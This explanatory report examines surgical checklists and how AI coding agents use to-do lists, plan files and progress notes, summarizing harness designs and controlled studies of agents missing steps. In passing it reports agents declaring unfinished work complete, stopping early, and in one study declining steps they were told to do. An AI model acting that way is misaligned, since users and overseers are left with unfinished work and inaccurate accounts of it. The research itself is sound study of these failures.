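The clearest recovery came at a hospital in Adelaide. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 3.5 percent of the operations observed there met the researchers' standard for using the checklist. After staff worked through five rounds of trying a change, studying the result and adjusting, that share rose to 63 percent. The project had no comparison hospital, but an increase this large is unlikely to be chance.

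Teamwork improved and staff used the checklist more faithfully after the two academic hospitals redesigned and reintroduced it. Physician's Weekly reports that the researchers observed 161 operations before the re-launch and 91 at the end of the study. The average teamwork score rose from 37.1 to 42.4 points. After adjustment, the gain was 4.3 points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 5.7). Device-related interruptions fell by 86.5 percent, with a very wide confidence interval of 22 to 98 percent. The re-launch combined several changes, so these results do not show how much the new list contributed.

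Overdyk, Dowling and colleagues (2016) put feedback to a stronger test in *Remote video auditing with real-time feedback in an academic surgical suite*. They equipped operating rooms with remote video auditing and randomized them in groups. They report that auditing with real-time feedback improved measures of safety and efficiency. Random assignment makes it less likely that the better teams happened to get the feedback. In Switzerland, Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues (2022), in *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, studied a simpler version in which colleagues watch a team use the checklist and comment immediately. They wanted to find out whether hospitals could carry this out as planned and whether staff would accept it, rather than whether patients did better.

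The evidence that leadership helps is mostly indirect. Teams in South Carolina with stronger clinical leadership completed more of the checklist, but they may have been better teams in general. Projects in five UK hospitals tested teamwork training, changes to how work was organized, and both together. Combining them worked better than either alone, according to OR Manager. A supportive surgeon may therefore help most when the checklist also fits the team's work.

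Checklist use may decline again after it has been restored, as flight-control checks did within about a year of their best month after the Bedford crash. Staff interviewed for *International perspectives on modifications to the surgical safety checklist* (Turley, Elam and Brindle, 2023) supported reviewing the list routinely. Brindle also plans for enthusiasm to fade and treats further re-launches as a normal part of keeping a checklist in use.

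## How do to-do lists, plan files and progress notes work in an AI agent?

A pilot has to remember to start a checklist and to come back to it after an interruption. An AI agent's harness can take over both jobs by putting the list into the model's input before every action. Some harnesses do this, while others leave the list in the conversation or in a file that the agent has to open.

### One turn of an agent's work

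A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Everything it takes into account, including what it did a minute ago, has to be in the text that the harness sends. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness and published its prompts, so it is possible to follow a single turn:

1. The harness assembles the input from its general instructions, the user's request, the history of earlier actions and results, and the current to-do list.
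2. The model writes some reasoning and asks for one or more tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test.
3. The harness checks that the agent may make these calls, runs them, and cuts any result longer than 24,000 characters.
4. The harness adds the reasoning, the calls and the results to the history, and the next turn begins.

A task can take up to 300 such turns, and the history grows with each one. When it reaches 60 percent of the usable context window, the harness replaces large older results with short notes that give each result's length and how to retrieve it. If the history still takes up more than 85 percent, the harness calls the same model separately to summarize the oldest events. It keeps the user's request and at least the last two turns word for word.

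The prompt for this summary requires the goal, the pending work, the errors so far and the next step, among other things, so the summary is also a kind of written task state. But the model has to write it all at once from a long transcript, whereas an agent adds to a to-do list as it works.

### Three places for the list

Where the list is stored determines what it survives:

| Place | Long history | Compaction | New session | Main cost |
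|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Survives, but gets further from the latest text | Survives only if the summary includes it | Lost | Old versions take up space |
| Harness, which re-inserts it every turn | Survives, always near the end of the input | Survives | Lost unless the harness also saves it to disk | The list adds to the input on every turn |
| File | Survives | Survives | Survives | The agent has to open and update it |

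An agent can keep a list in its conversation history without any special mechanism. It writes the list once, in a message or a tool call, and the list stays at that point while newer text accumulates after it.

Fan and colleagues use re-insertion. Their harness stores the list separately and adds a fresh copy to each input without keeping the copy in the history. Leaving out the old copies greatly reduces the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model reads. If a list takes up 200 tokens and the task takes 100 turns, the copies add 200 tokens to each call and 20,000 over the whole task. If every copy stayed in the history, the last call alone would include 20,000 tokens of lists, and all the calls together would include about a million. The harness does not write the list to disk, so the list disappears when the session ends.

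With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude models can keep notes in a directory that later sessions can read. Anthropic's software automatically adds instructions to look in this directory before doing anything else and to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", because the context window might be reset at any moment and any unrecorded progress would be lost.

Agents need an instruction to read their plan files because a plan file, like a checklist, helps only if it is read. Fan and colleagues found that agents rarely used a tool for retrieving old results that the harness had removed from the history. In 36 of the 64 settings with this tool, no agent used it. Agents called it an average of 0.54 times per task with the smallest context window and 0.007 times with the largest. This is only indirect evidence about plan files, because an agent that needs an old result can often run the command again.

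### The fields and rules of a to-do tool

In the to-do tool that Fan and colleagues built, each item has three fields. One describes the step as an instruction, such as "Fix the parser". Another gives its status, which is pending, in progress or completed. The third describes the step as an activity, such as "Fixing the parser", which suits a progress display. The prompts give the model these rules:

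- If the task has about three steps or more, write the list before doing anything else.
- Keep exactly one item in progress.
- Mark an item completed as soon as it is done, without saving up several to mark together.
- Add new tasks on discovering them.
- Send the complete list with every update, because it replaces the previous one.

Marking one item as in progress shows where the work stopped, which an ordinary paper checklist does not. Marking each item as soon as it is finished matters because the harness can compact the history at any time. If this happens after the agent finishes a step but before it marks the step as done, the list still shows the step as open, and the agent may repeat it. That wastes time but leaves nothing out. An agent that waits and marks several items together has to rely on whatever account of them is still in the history.

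*CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) describes a similar to-do list tool for an agent that turns written descriptions of scheduling problems and puzzles into programs. Each item has an identifier, a text, a status and a priority. The tool enforces a limit of one item in progress, so the limit does not depend on the model following an instruction.

If an agent rewrites its whole to-do list with every update, it can lose a step by leaving it out of the new version, which won't show that anything is missing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally had a tool that worked this way, called TodoWrite. Anthropic has since introduced Task tools that add or change one item per call, so an unfinished item stays on the list unless the agent explicitly deletes it. These tools can also record which tasks depend on others and who is responsible for each.

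The harness can prompt the agent at other times too. In the harness that Fan and colleagues built, the first turn includes a reminder to write a list, and later turns include the list and a reminder to keep it current. If the agent makes the same call five times in a row, the harness prompts it to move on or try something else. After eight identical failures in a row, the harness ends the run.

These reminders have an advantage over human memory because they arrive whether or not the agent is keeping track. But the harness only repeats what the agent has written. It cannot detect whether a pending step is now due, or whether the agent has done the steps marked completed.

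### A worked example

Take again the request for a password-reset page with limited attempts and a full test run. This invented trace shows the list after each main event, in a harness that re-inserts it every turn:

| Turn | Event | Read login code | Build page | Limit attempts | Keep reset links out of log | Run all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes four items | In progress | Pending | Pending | – | Pending |
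| 5 | It finishes reading the code | Completed | In progress | Pending | – | Pending |
| 9 | It discovers that the server logs every link, including secret reset links | Completed | In progress | Pending | Pending | Pending |
| 16 | The page works | Completed | Completed | In progress | Pending | Pending |
| 18 | The harness compacts the history | Completed | Completed | In progress | Pending | Pending |
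| 23 | The limit works | Completed | Completed | Completed | In progress | Pending |
| 26 | The links no longer appear in the log | Completed | Completed | Completed | Completed | In progress |
| 27 | Two tests fail | Completed | Completed | Completed | Completed | In progress |
| 31 | All tests pass | Completed | Completed | Completed | Completed | Completed |

The item about the log depends most on the list. The user never asked for it, so the agent cannot recover it by rereading the request. The agent discovered the problem on turn 9, and by turn 18 that discovery is old enough for the harness to summarize. If the summary leaves it out and there is no list, the agent will probably finish a page that works but leave secret links in the log.

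By turn 16 the agent has reached the main goal, but the list still shows three open items. On turn 27 the agent has run the tests but not all of them have passed, so the status has to stay "in progress", although the tool would let the agent write "completed".

A list can also show an omission before the work begins. A user who sees that the first version has no item for the tests can correct it on turn 1. *Task lists as instruction mirrors*, samsen-knowledge's notes on using Claude Code, recommends reading the list to check how the model has interpreted the instructions.

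### Handing work over to a new session

Some projects are too long for one context window even with compaction. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared such a project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic had given an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 a short prompt to build a copy of its claude.ai website, and the agent failed in two ways.

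The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. Its context window then filled up partway through a feature, so the next session started with that feature half-built and undocumented. The agent had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the basic application working again. Compaction did not solve this, because the summary did not always include clear instructions for what came next.

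Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would sometimes see that much of the work was done and declare the job finished. People also tend to forget the last steps of a task, such as taking the original out of the photocopier, but they once knew about those steps. The agent had no record of the remaining features in its new session, so it judged from what it could see.

Anthropic's solution starts with a first session called the initializer agent. It writes a progress file, a script that starts the application, and a list of every feature the finished product should have. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry contains a description of the feature, the steps for testing it, and a field showing whether it passes, which starts as "false". The initializer also makes a first commit in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project's files.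 A commit is one saved version with a short description.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, list what each later session does:

1. It finds the working directory and reads the progress record.
2. It runs the startup script and a quick test to make sure that the application works.
3. It chooses exactly one feature that does not yet pass.
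4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it commits the code and marks the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, a new session begins with an empty context window.

Working on one feature at a time makes an agent less likely to run out of context partway through a feature. If it does, the last commit still holds a working version. The feature list helps keep the agent from declaring success too early, because an agent that sees a working application also sees how many entries are still marked "false".

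Marking every feature as failing at the start also makes the more likely mistake, in which a session builds a feature but stops before updating the list, less harmful. The next session will test or rebuild something that already works. A list that recorded only finished work would not show what was missing.

However, if the initializer leaves a feature off the list, later sessions have no reason to build it. Wilson notes that the initializer could also force later sessions to carry out mistaken design choices by writing out hundreds of features.

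An agent can also damage the list. Anthropic's team stored it as JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, which is ordinary text with simple formatting.

Anthropic now recommends the same pattern in its documentation for the memory tool. In the first session, the agent creates a progress log and a feature checklist. In each later session, it reads both at the start and updates the log before the session ends. An agent that updates its notes only at the end can lose everything from that session if the context window fills up first, so the tool automatically instructs the model to record progress as it works.

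### Compaction or a fresh start?

Anthropic's 2025 harness deliberately started new sessions, even though compaction would have let the old ones continue. In March 2026, the company explained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Clearing the window and starting again from written notes stopped this behavior, whereas shortening the history through compaction did not.

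A fresh start depends on the notes much more than compaction does. After compaction, an agent still has a summary and its most recent turns, but a new session has only the files, so a decision that nobody wrote down is lost unless the code makes it obvious. Fresh starts also add delay and cost, because each session has to read the notes and work out the current state of the task.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending its work too early, and Anthropic removed the fresh starts from its next harness. Prabaker and Wilson place the change at Opus 4.6, one model later. They still keep shared files on disk because compaction loses information and its summaries can drift from what happened.

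### Restoring information and repeating it

A written list can help an agent by restoring information that is no longer in the context window, or by repeating information that is still there so that it keeps influencing what the model does.

Restoring is the simpler case, and resembles one shift leaving a logbook for the next. University of Maryland course notes compare a coding agent to a capable new teammate whose memory resets every session, so everything it needs to know must be written down. People rarely depend on notes so completely. An engineer who returns to a project the next morning remembers much of it and can tell when a note looks wrong. A new session has no such memory, but it can check the notes against the code and the commits.

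Repeating text the model already has can help, because models often use information less well when it is buried in a long input. slhck.info (2026), the blog of a programmer who works with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, calls this "context rot" and says it can start well before the context window is full. When it starts depends on the model and the task. Anthropic also warns Claude Code users that performance gets worse as the window fills.

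The position of text in the input also matters. For prompts with long documents, Anthropic recommends putting the question at the end, which improved answers by up to 30 percent in its tests, though this figure is for questions about documents, not to-do lists. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated and were more likely to follow those at the end of the window than those at the start. A harness that re-inserts the to-do list at the end of every input puts it in the more favorable position.

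A cue can remind people of a task without adding any information about it. In an experiment by Dodhia and Dismukes, an "End of interruption" message prompted most people to return to the task they had left. Re-inserting a list can similarly draw an agent's attention to an item already in its input. However, a person has to retrieve an intention from memory at the right moment, while the model receives the whole input on every call and may give too little weight to a distant line.

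The two effects are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, because a long task both buries information and triggers compaction. An experimenter could isolate repetition by keeping the full history and having every agent write a list, but re-inserting the list for only half of them. Repetition will become less useful if models get better at handling long inputs, but a new session will still start with nothing unless the information was saved.

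### What coding agents use in late 2026

Claude Code has changed as this reasoning would predict. Anthropic now turns on its to-do tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. It says newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Developers can still turn the tools on for newer models, but Anthropic recommends this only for applications that log the agent's activity or show its progress to users.

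Anthropic does not report how many steps the newer models miss with and without the tools. It did find "no measurable loss" on its coding tests after removing more than 80 percent of Claude Code's general instructions for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. But it removed many kinds of instructions, so the result does not isolate the effect of to-do lists.

Agents still commonly use files. Claude Code has long stored its plans in Markdown files, and Anthropic now also suggests richer references, such as a detailed set of tests that the finished program must pass. These tests specify the requirements and provide a way to check whether the program meets them. The memory tool works with all Claude models from Claude 4 onward.

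Other companies' agents use similar files. Awesome Copilot, a collection of shared instructions for GitHub Copilot, includes a "memory bank" with a progress file that records what works, what remains to be built and any known problems. Each task also has its own file, and an index lists each task's status. According to a post on the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI advises teams that use Codex to keep execution plans and decision logs alongside the code, where the agent can find them.

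Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the same pattern secure, easier to monitor and able to recover from failures.

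## Do to-do lists make AI agents miss fewer steps?

Researchers can test a to-do list on an AI agent more cleanly than a checklist on a surgical team, because they can give the same model the same tasks with and without the list and change nothing else. But most of these tests measure how many tasks the agent solves, not how many steps it misses, and an agent can fail for other reasons or succeed despite missing a step.

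### The same models with and without a list

Fan and colleagues tested four models in their harness, which normally re-inserts the to-do list on every turn. To switch the list off, they removed the to-do tool, its instructions, the reminders and the re-inserted copy. Three models came from the Nemotron-3 family, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, which are real problems from GitHub software projects, and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

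| Model | SWE-Bench tasks solved, without and with the list | SWE-Bench runs that ended without an edit | Cost per SWE-Bench task | Terminal-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% to 25.2% | 68.6% to 27.8% | $0.02 to $0.09 | 9.0% to 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% to 44.0% | 15.6% to 24.4% | $0.25 to $0.34 | 28.1% to 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% to 65.8% | 1.4% to 2.4% | $3.31 to $2.33 | 46.1% to 44.9% |
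| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% to 68.6% | 2.0% to 1.2% | $4.65 to $3.14 | 39.3% to 37.1% |

The only statistically significant difference in tasks solved was the weakest model's gain on SWE-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, that model went from solving 8 tasks to 12. Each model tried each task once per setting, so the stronger models' small declines may be chance. A real change of a few points in either direction could also have gone undetected.

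The weakest model's median run on SWE-Bench lasted 5 turns without the list and 40 with it. Most runs without the list ended while the model was still looking for the relevant code. Fixing a program requires changing a file, so a run that ends without an edit has missed an essential step. This is the study's closest measure of omission errors.

The whole gain from the list came from more runs getting as far as editing a file, not from better edits. Among the runs that changed a file, about 43 percent solved the task without the list and about 35 percent with it, perhaps because the additional runs that reached an edit were on harder tasks. The list seems to have kept the model working when it would otherwise have quit, which differs from reminding a pilot of a forgotten switch.

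The 120B model, by contrast, ended more runs without an edit when it had the list (122 of 500, compared with 78 of 500 without it), and more of its runs stalled while searching for the right code. Fan and colleagues don't explain this difference or report a significance test for it, but a difference of 44 runs out of 500 is more than chance would usually produce. The model still solved nearly as many tasks with the list, so it may have failed many of the additional runs without an edit anyway.

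### Fewer checks after the edit

For the two strongest models, the to-do list cut the cost of a SWE-Bench task by about 30 percent. The median run fell from 108 to 74 turns for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Fan and colleagues used a language model to label each turn by type of work and found that most of the turns saved were checks after the edit. They call these checks redundant and conclude that the list mainly helps a strong model stop at the right time.

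The success rates give this some support. If the extra checks had been catching many errors, dropping them should have lowered the rates by more than 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points. Nuclear risk analysts give no credit to a check that the same crew makes immediately and in the same place, and an agent that rereads its own code is making much the same kind of check. Running a test is different, because the result can contradict what the agent believes.

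However, SWE-Bench scores only whether the program behaves correctly on a fixed set of tests. If an agent skips a check that would have revealed something those tests don't cover, such as secret links in a log, its score won't reflect the loss. Using the list may also reduce the number of tasks solved on the benchmark itself. Taken at face value, the 550B model's results mean that running without the list cost $490 more over 500 tasks and solved ten more of them, or about $49 for each additional solution. That is well worth paying to fix a fault in a payment system, but not a minor bug.

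An agent that stops when it has ticked every item will make a final check only if that check is on the list. Pilots have the same problem when they go straight to the checklist without first doing the setup from memory.

### When the list gets in the way

Szeider tested a to-do tool with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 20 easy and 20 hard scheduling, packing and logic problems. The agent attempted each problem three times with the tool and three times without it. On the easy problems, it succeeded in 59 of 60 runs without the tool and all 60 with it, but with the tool it used about three times as many tokens and took twice as long. On the hard problems, its successes fell from 52 of 60 without the tool to 45 with it, and it used more tokens with the tool on 18 of the 20 problems.

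A drop of seven runs in 60 could be chance, especially since runs of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Individual problems showed larger changes, in both directions. Three of the hard problems that the agent solved in every run without the tool were not solved in any run with it. On three others, the agent succeeded in one of nine runs without the tool and five of nine with it.

One of the three problems lost was a basketball schedule with nine kinds of constraint, including home and away patterns, rival pairings and fixed dates, which is the kind of task a list ought to help with most. The agent used an average of 752,000 tokens per run without the tool and 181,000 with it, so with the tool it apparently stopped far too soon. On another lost problem, the puzzle of taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, it used more than four times as many tokens with the tool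 and still failed. Szeider suggests that keeping track of tasks sometimes distracted the agent, and now leaves the tool off by default.

A to-do list should help most by restoring information that the model no longer has, but neither study tested this much. Szeider's agent kept its entire history in the model's input. Fan and colleagues tested the list only with their largest context window, which only about a tenth of runs overflowed when the harness did nothing to shorten the history. In most runs, then, the list could do little more than repeat what the input already contained.

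*FS-Researcher* (2026) comes closer to testing a record that agents need to continue their work. Its agents write research reports over many rounds and keep files that track their progress. When the researchers removed these files and replaced the organized notes with a single flat one, the agents had to judge their progress in later rounds from the draft alone. The reports' scores fell by 7.95 points for insight but only 3.58 for comprehensiveness, which is the closer of the two to a measure of omissions. The researchers made both changes at once, so the effect of losing the progress files can't be separated from the effect of losing the organized notes.

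### Counting what agents leave out

Success rates don't reliably measure how many steps an agent misses. In the password-reset example, an agent could skip running the tests and still pass a benchmark that only tries out the page. It could also do every step and fail because it allowed fifty attempts an hour instead of five. A to-do list could therefore prevent many omissions and hardly change the success rate, or raise the success rate for other reasons.

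Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, counted missing items directly. They gave agents design projects that each called for 24 files, such as images, documents and videos. Their system keeps a written record of the requested files, requirements and decisions, and gives the agent planning tools. Whenever the agent stops, a program lists any missing files in a new request. In 19 projects with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they compared this system with a version that lacked the record, the planning tools and the check for missing files, and with the same reduced version plus a general prompt to keep working.

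| What happens when the agent stops | Files missing | Requirements not met | Model cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 26.1% | 42.5% | $0.48 |
| A general prompt tells it to keep working | 3.1% | 24.7% | $1.30 |
| The full system names the missing files | 3.9% | 9.6% | $0.43 |

When the run simply ended, agents left out about six of the 24 files on average, and 6 of the 19 runs delivered fewer than half the files. A prompt that named no files fixed this as well as the full system did, so the agents must have been able to work out what was missing once prompted to continue. The "End of interruption" message in Dodhia and Dismukes's experiment worked in much the same way on people.

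The written record mattered more for details. Ren and colleagues count a requirement as met only if every file it applies to satisfies it, so a name that is correct on two posters out of three counts as a miss. Agents missed about a quarter of the requirements with the general prompt and about a tenth with the full system, including details they got wrong as well as details they left out. The full system also cost a third as much, largely because its agents did not keep producing files they already had. Because the reduced version lacked three features, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the written record.

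Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Workspace*, describe a similar weakness in 18 models that had to produce documents from folders of recordings, images and text. As the history grew, agents lost track of requirements and of what they had already found. Some stopped too early, while others kept searching for information they did not need. To address this, the researchers added an entry for each requirement, with what would complete it and what is still missing. They introduced these entries together with a new way of storing images and sound, so their results don't isolate the effect of the entries.

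### Showing, telling and enforcing

An accurate list doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how much this matters by giving agents the same information in progressively stronger forms.

Their agents ran an invented purchasing project. Some steps had to wait for others, and over 44 turns a scripted user asked for steps out of order, canceled one, and brought up finished steps again. The agent carried out a step by writing the step's code and the current work-order number, so a program could score every answer exactly. A run succeeded only if the agent did each due step exactly once, repeated a step only when clearly told to, and did nothing else. The table gives the share of successful runs for projects with ten steps.

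| What the agent receives | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan and the conversation | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Also an accurate checklist on every turn | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instead, an instruction such as "already done" or "execute now" | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, and software that refuses wrong steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist helped much less than the instruction, and with ten steps it did not help the reasoning model. But in projects with 15 steps and more links between them, it raised that model's success from 63 to 88 percent. A model that can track ten steps without a checklist may still need one when a project has 15.

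The agent typically failed by repeating a step it had already finished, not by skipping one. In one run, it noted that the checklist showed a step as done, then did the step again. Repeating a step would rarely matter when checking a flap setting, but an agent that places an order twice does real damage.

Agents did better with a list they kept themselves than with the accurate one the researchers supplied. In two settings, the larger model without reasoning succeeded in 70 and 79 percent of runs with its own list, compared with 55 and 59 percent with the supplied one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state influences an agent more than reading it. Being told to keep a list may also have made the agent more careful.

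Omissions were common in one condition, where the researchers replaced the full conversation with the plan, a few retrieved memories and the last two exchanges. The larger model succeeded in no more than 2 percent of those runs, mostly because it left steps out. This supports the idea that agents omit steps mainly when they lose the record of the work. Pilots who omit a step usually still know it and lack only a cue.

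Omissions also made up most of the errors that remained under enforcement. Software can block a wrong action but can't make the agent carry out a missing one. Zhang and colleagues traced the causes of 68 such omissions by the larger model. In 35, the software had misread the project plan and blocked a step that was due. In 17, the agent declined a step it had been told to do, and in 16 it wrote the wrong code or work-order number.

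A strong instruction can cause an omission when the list behind it is wrong. The researchers had another model reword the user's requests, after which the software matched about 98 percent of turns to the right step, down from 100 percent. With 44 turns in a run, that is about one mistake per run. The success rate with instructions fell from 92 to 58 percent. In a typical failure, the software wrongly marked a step as done in its instruction to the agent, and the agent followed the instruction and skipped the step. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did no worse than before.

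Zhang and colleagues found the same danger in PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognizes the right moment to do something it planned earlier. This is close to the prospective memory that pilots depend on. The smaller model scored 0.63 with the conversation alone and 0.72 when it also saw a record of its intentions. The score dropped to 0.55 when software determined what was due and enforced it. The software blocked about 22 of the agent's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

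A smaller study with robots also separates a stored plan from an enforced one. Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, tested four models in simulated offices, hospitals, factories and homes. In the hardest task, the robot followed a user to an area with a red shelf, memorized it, and had to lead the user back there after some unrelated conversation. Each model had 20 trials in each of four conditions:

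| Condition | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2 | GPT-4o | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 35 of 80 |
| A plan, not stored | 7 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 43 of 80 |
| A stored plan | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 45 of 80 |
| A stored plan that the software enforces | 11 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 54 of 80 |

In the last condition, the robot could use only the tool that came next in its plan, unless it made a new plan. Making and storing a plan worked almost no better than just making one. Enforcing the plan helped the two GPT-OSS models most and did not change GPT-4o's result. With 20 trials per cell, a difference of four successes could easily be chance, and Mahmud and colleagues treat their figures only as indications. The counts also cover only whether the robot reached the shelf, not which steps it missed.

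### What stronger models still miss

Anthropic has turned its to-do tools off by default for its newer models, which fits the finding that stronger models solve about as many tasks without a list. These models may still benefit from other kinds of written state.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, tested Claude Opus 5 on desktop tasks using openJiuwen, agent software from Huawei. Their harness keeps its own record of what the screen does not show: how many actions the agent has left, which windows have unsaved changes, and which actions keep failing. It warns the agent about these and repeats a short briefing on the task before every call. On 93 tasks that involved several applications, the agent scored 83.2 points with these signals. Without the signals, it scored 77.1 when it could see only the latest screenshot and 78.1 when it could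 see every screenshot.

The normal setting keeps three screenshots in view, so both comparisons changed two things at once, and part of the loss may come from the screenshots. Each setting also ran only once, and Yu and colleagues regard a difference of one or two tasks as ordinary variation. A loss of five or six points is larger than that, but it does not show which signal helped. The warning about unsaved changes guards against a simple omission, where the agent finishes an edit but never saves the file. Yu and colleagues do not report how often this happened with or without the warning.

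Ren and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a strong model rarely omits a whole file but often omits details within files or gets them wrong. On projects with 24 files, OpenAI's coding agent Codex delivered more than 97 percent of the files but met only 68.9 percent of the requirements. A user who only counts the files will not notice these errors. Ren and colleagues' own system met 91.9 percent of the requirements with the same model, but the two systems differ in many ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of a list.

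Anthropic found that a stronger model no longer needed to build one feature at a time but still benefited from a written specification. Its harness for building whole applications had a planner, a builder and a tester. The planner expanded a short request into a full specification. With Claude Opus 4.5, the builder worked in "sprints", one feature at a time. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints, and the builder still worked coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the builder began coding at once and produced an application with fewer features.

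This is a developer's account of a few projects, not a controlled trial. The user had asked for an application in a sentence or so, and the planner added most of the features, so its benefit isn't quite a reduction in omissions. The builder can still leave out parts of the larger task.

When Anthropic asked for a music production program, the agent building it left out required features, even though the requirements were written down before it started. The first round of testing found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the program had no instrument panels or visual effect editors. The second round found that the recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing. These gaps were found only when another agent tried to use the program.

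## Do AI agents follow the procedures written for them?

Many AI agents, like airline pilots, work from procedures that someone else wrote. These may be a plan in the developer's instructions, a file of rules for a software project, or the procedure a company's staff use. Unlike a to-do list that an agent writes for itself, such a procedure may not match the way the model would otherwise work. Most harnesses don't prevent the agent from ignoring it.

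### Measuring compliance with a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work on a task. The agents fixed bugs in a harness called SWE-agent, whose instructions include a plan with four phases:

1. Navigate: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
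3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validate: run new tests on the edited code.

The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Most of the runs used 497 problems from SWE-Bench Verified.

The compliance score is the geometric mean of three fractions, which is the cube root of their product. The first is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once. The second measures order, counting only the first occurrence of each phase. It is the length of the longest series of phases that follows the plan's order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. The third is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory together, so it falls below 1 when the agent performs a phase that isn't in the plan.

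In one trajectory, the agent read code for three steps, edited it in the fourth and submitted the result. Two of the four phases occurred, in the right order, with nothing extra:

(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63

In another, the agent completed all four phases but wrote its test before reading the code. Three of the four phases were in order, so the score was (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91. Neither agent fixed its bug.

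A skipped phase lowers both of the first two fractions, so the score penalizes omissions most. Leaving out one phase of four gives a score of 0.83, while adding one gives 0.93. But the score records only whether a phase occurred, so a test that checks the wrong thing still counts as reproduction.

### What happened when the plan changed

With the standard plan, every model except Devstral-small tended to skip the reproduction phase, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. Devstral-small usually completed all four phases in order, but it also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan did not mention.

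Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini often did not reproduce easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so many of its most compliant runs were on bugs it could not solve. Surgical studies have the opposite bias, because teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies.

Changing the plan and giving the models the same bugs avoids this problem:

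| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Remove it entirely | Fewer for every model, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Leave out reproduction | Fewer for every model |
| Leave out validation | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run existing tests at the start and end | Fewer for DeepSeek-V3, slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
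| Add a summary of the changes at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproducing | Moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | More for every model |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. Without a plan, a model falls back on a routine it learned in training. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the bug-reproduction phase.

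DeepSeek-R1's results make this effect look larger than it is. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 problems, and the harness eventually ended those runs. Adding the summary, which should have been harmless, caused the same failure on 413 problems. GPT-5 mini's results are clearer evidence, since its performance fell only slightly without a plan but sharply when the plan omitted validation.

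Adding a sensible step to a plan can make an agent perform worse. Developers often run existing tests before changing code, but DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when its plan required this. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long test output led the model to focus on setting up the test environment instead of fixing the bug.

Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models, but it raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, the gain probably did not come from restoring skipped phases. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from straying into, for example, unrelated directories. They did not test a reminder without the plan. In the design projects that Ren and colleagues studied, a general prompt to keep working recovered most of the missing files, so a general reminder might have helped here too.

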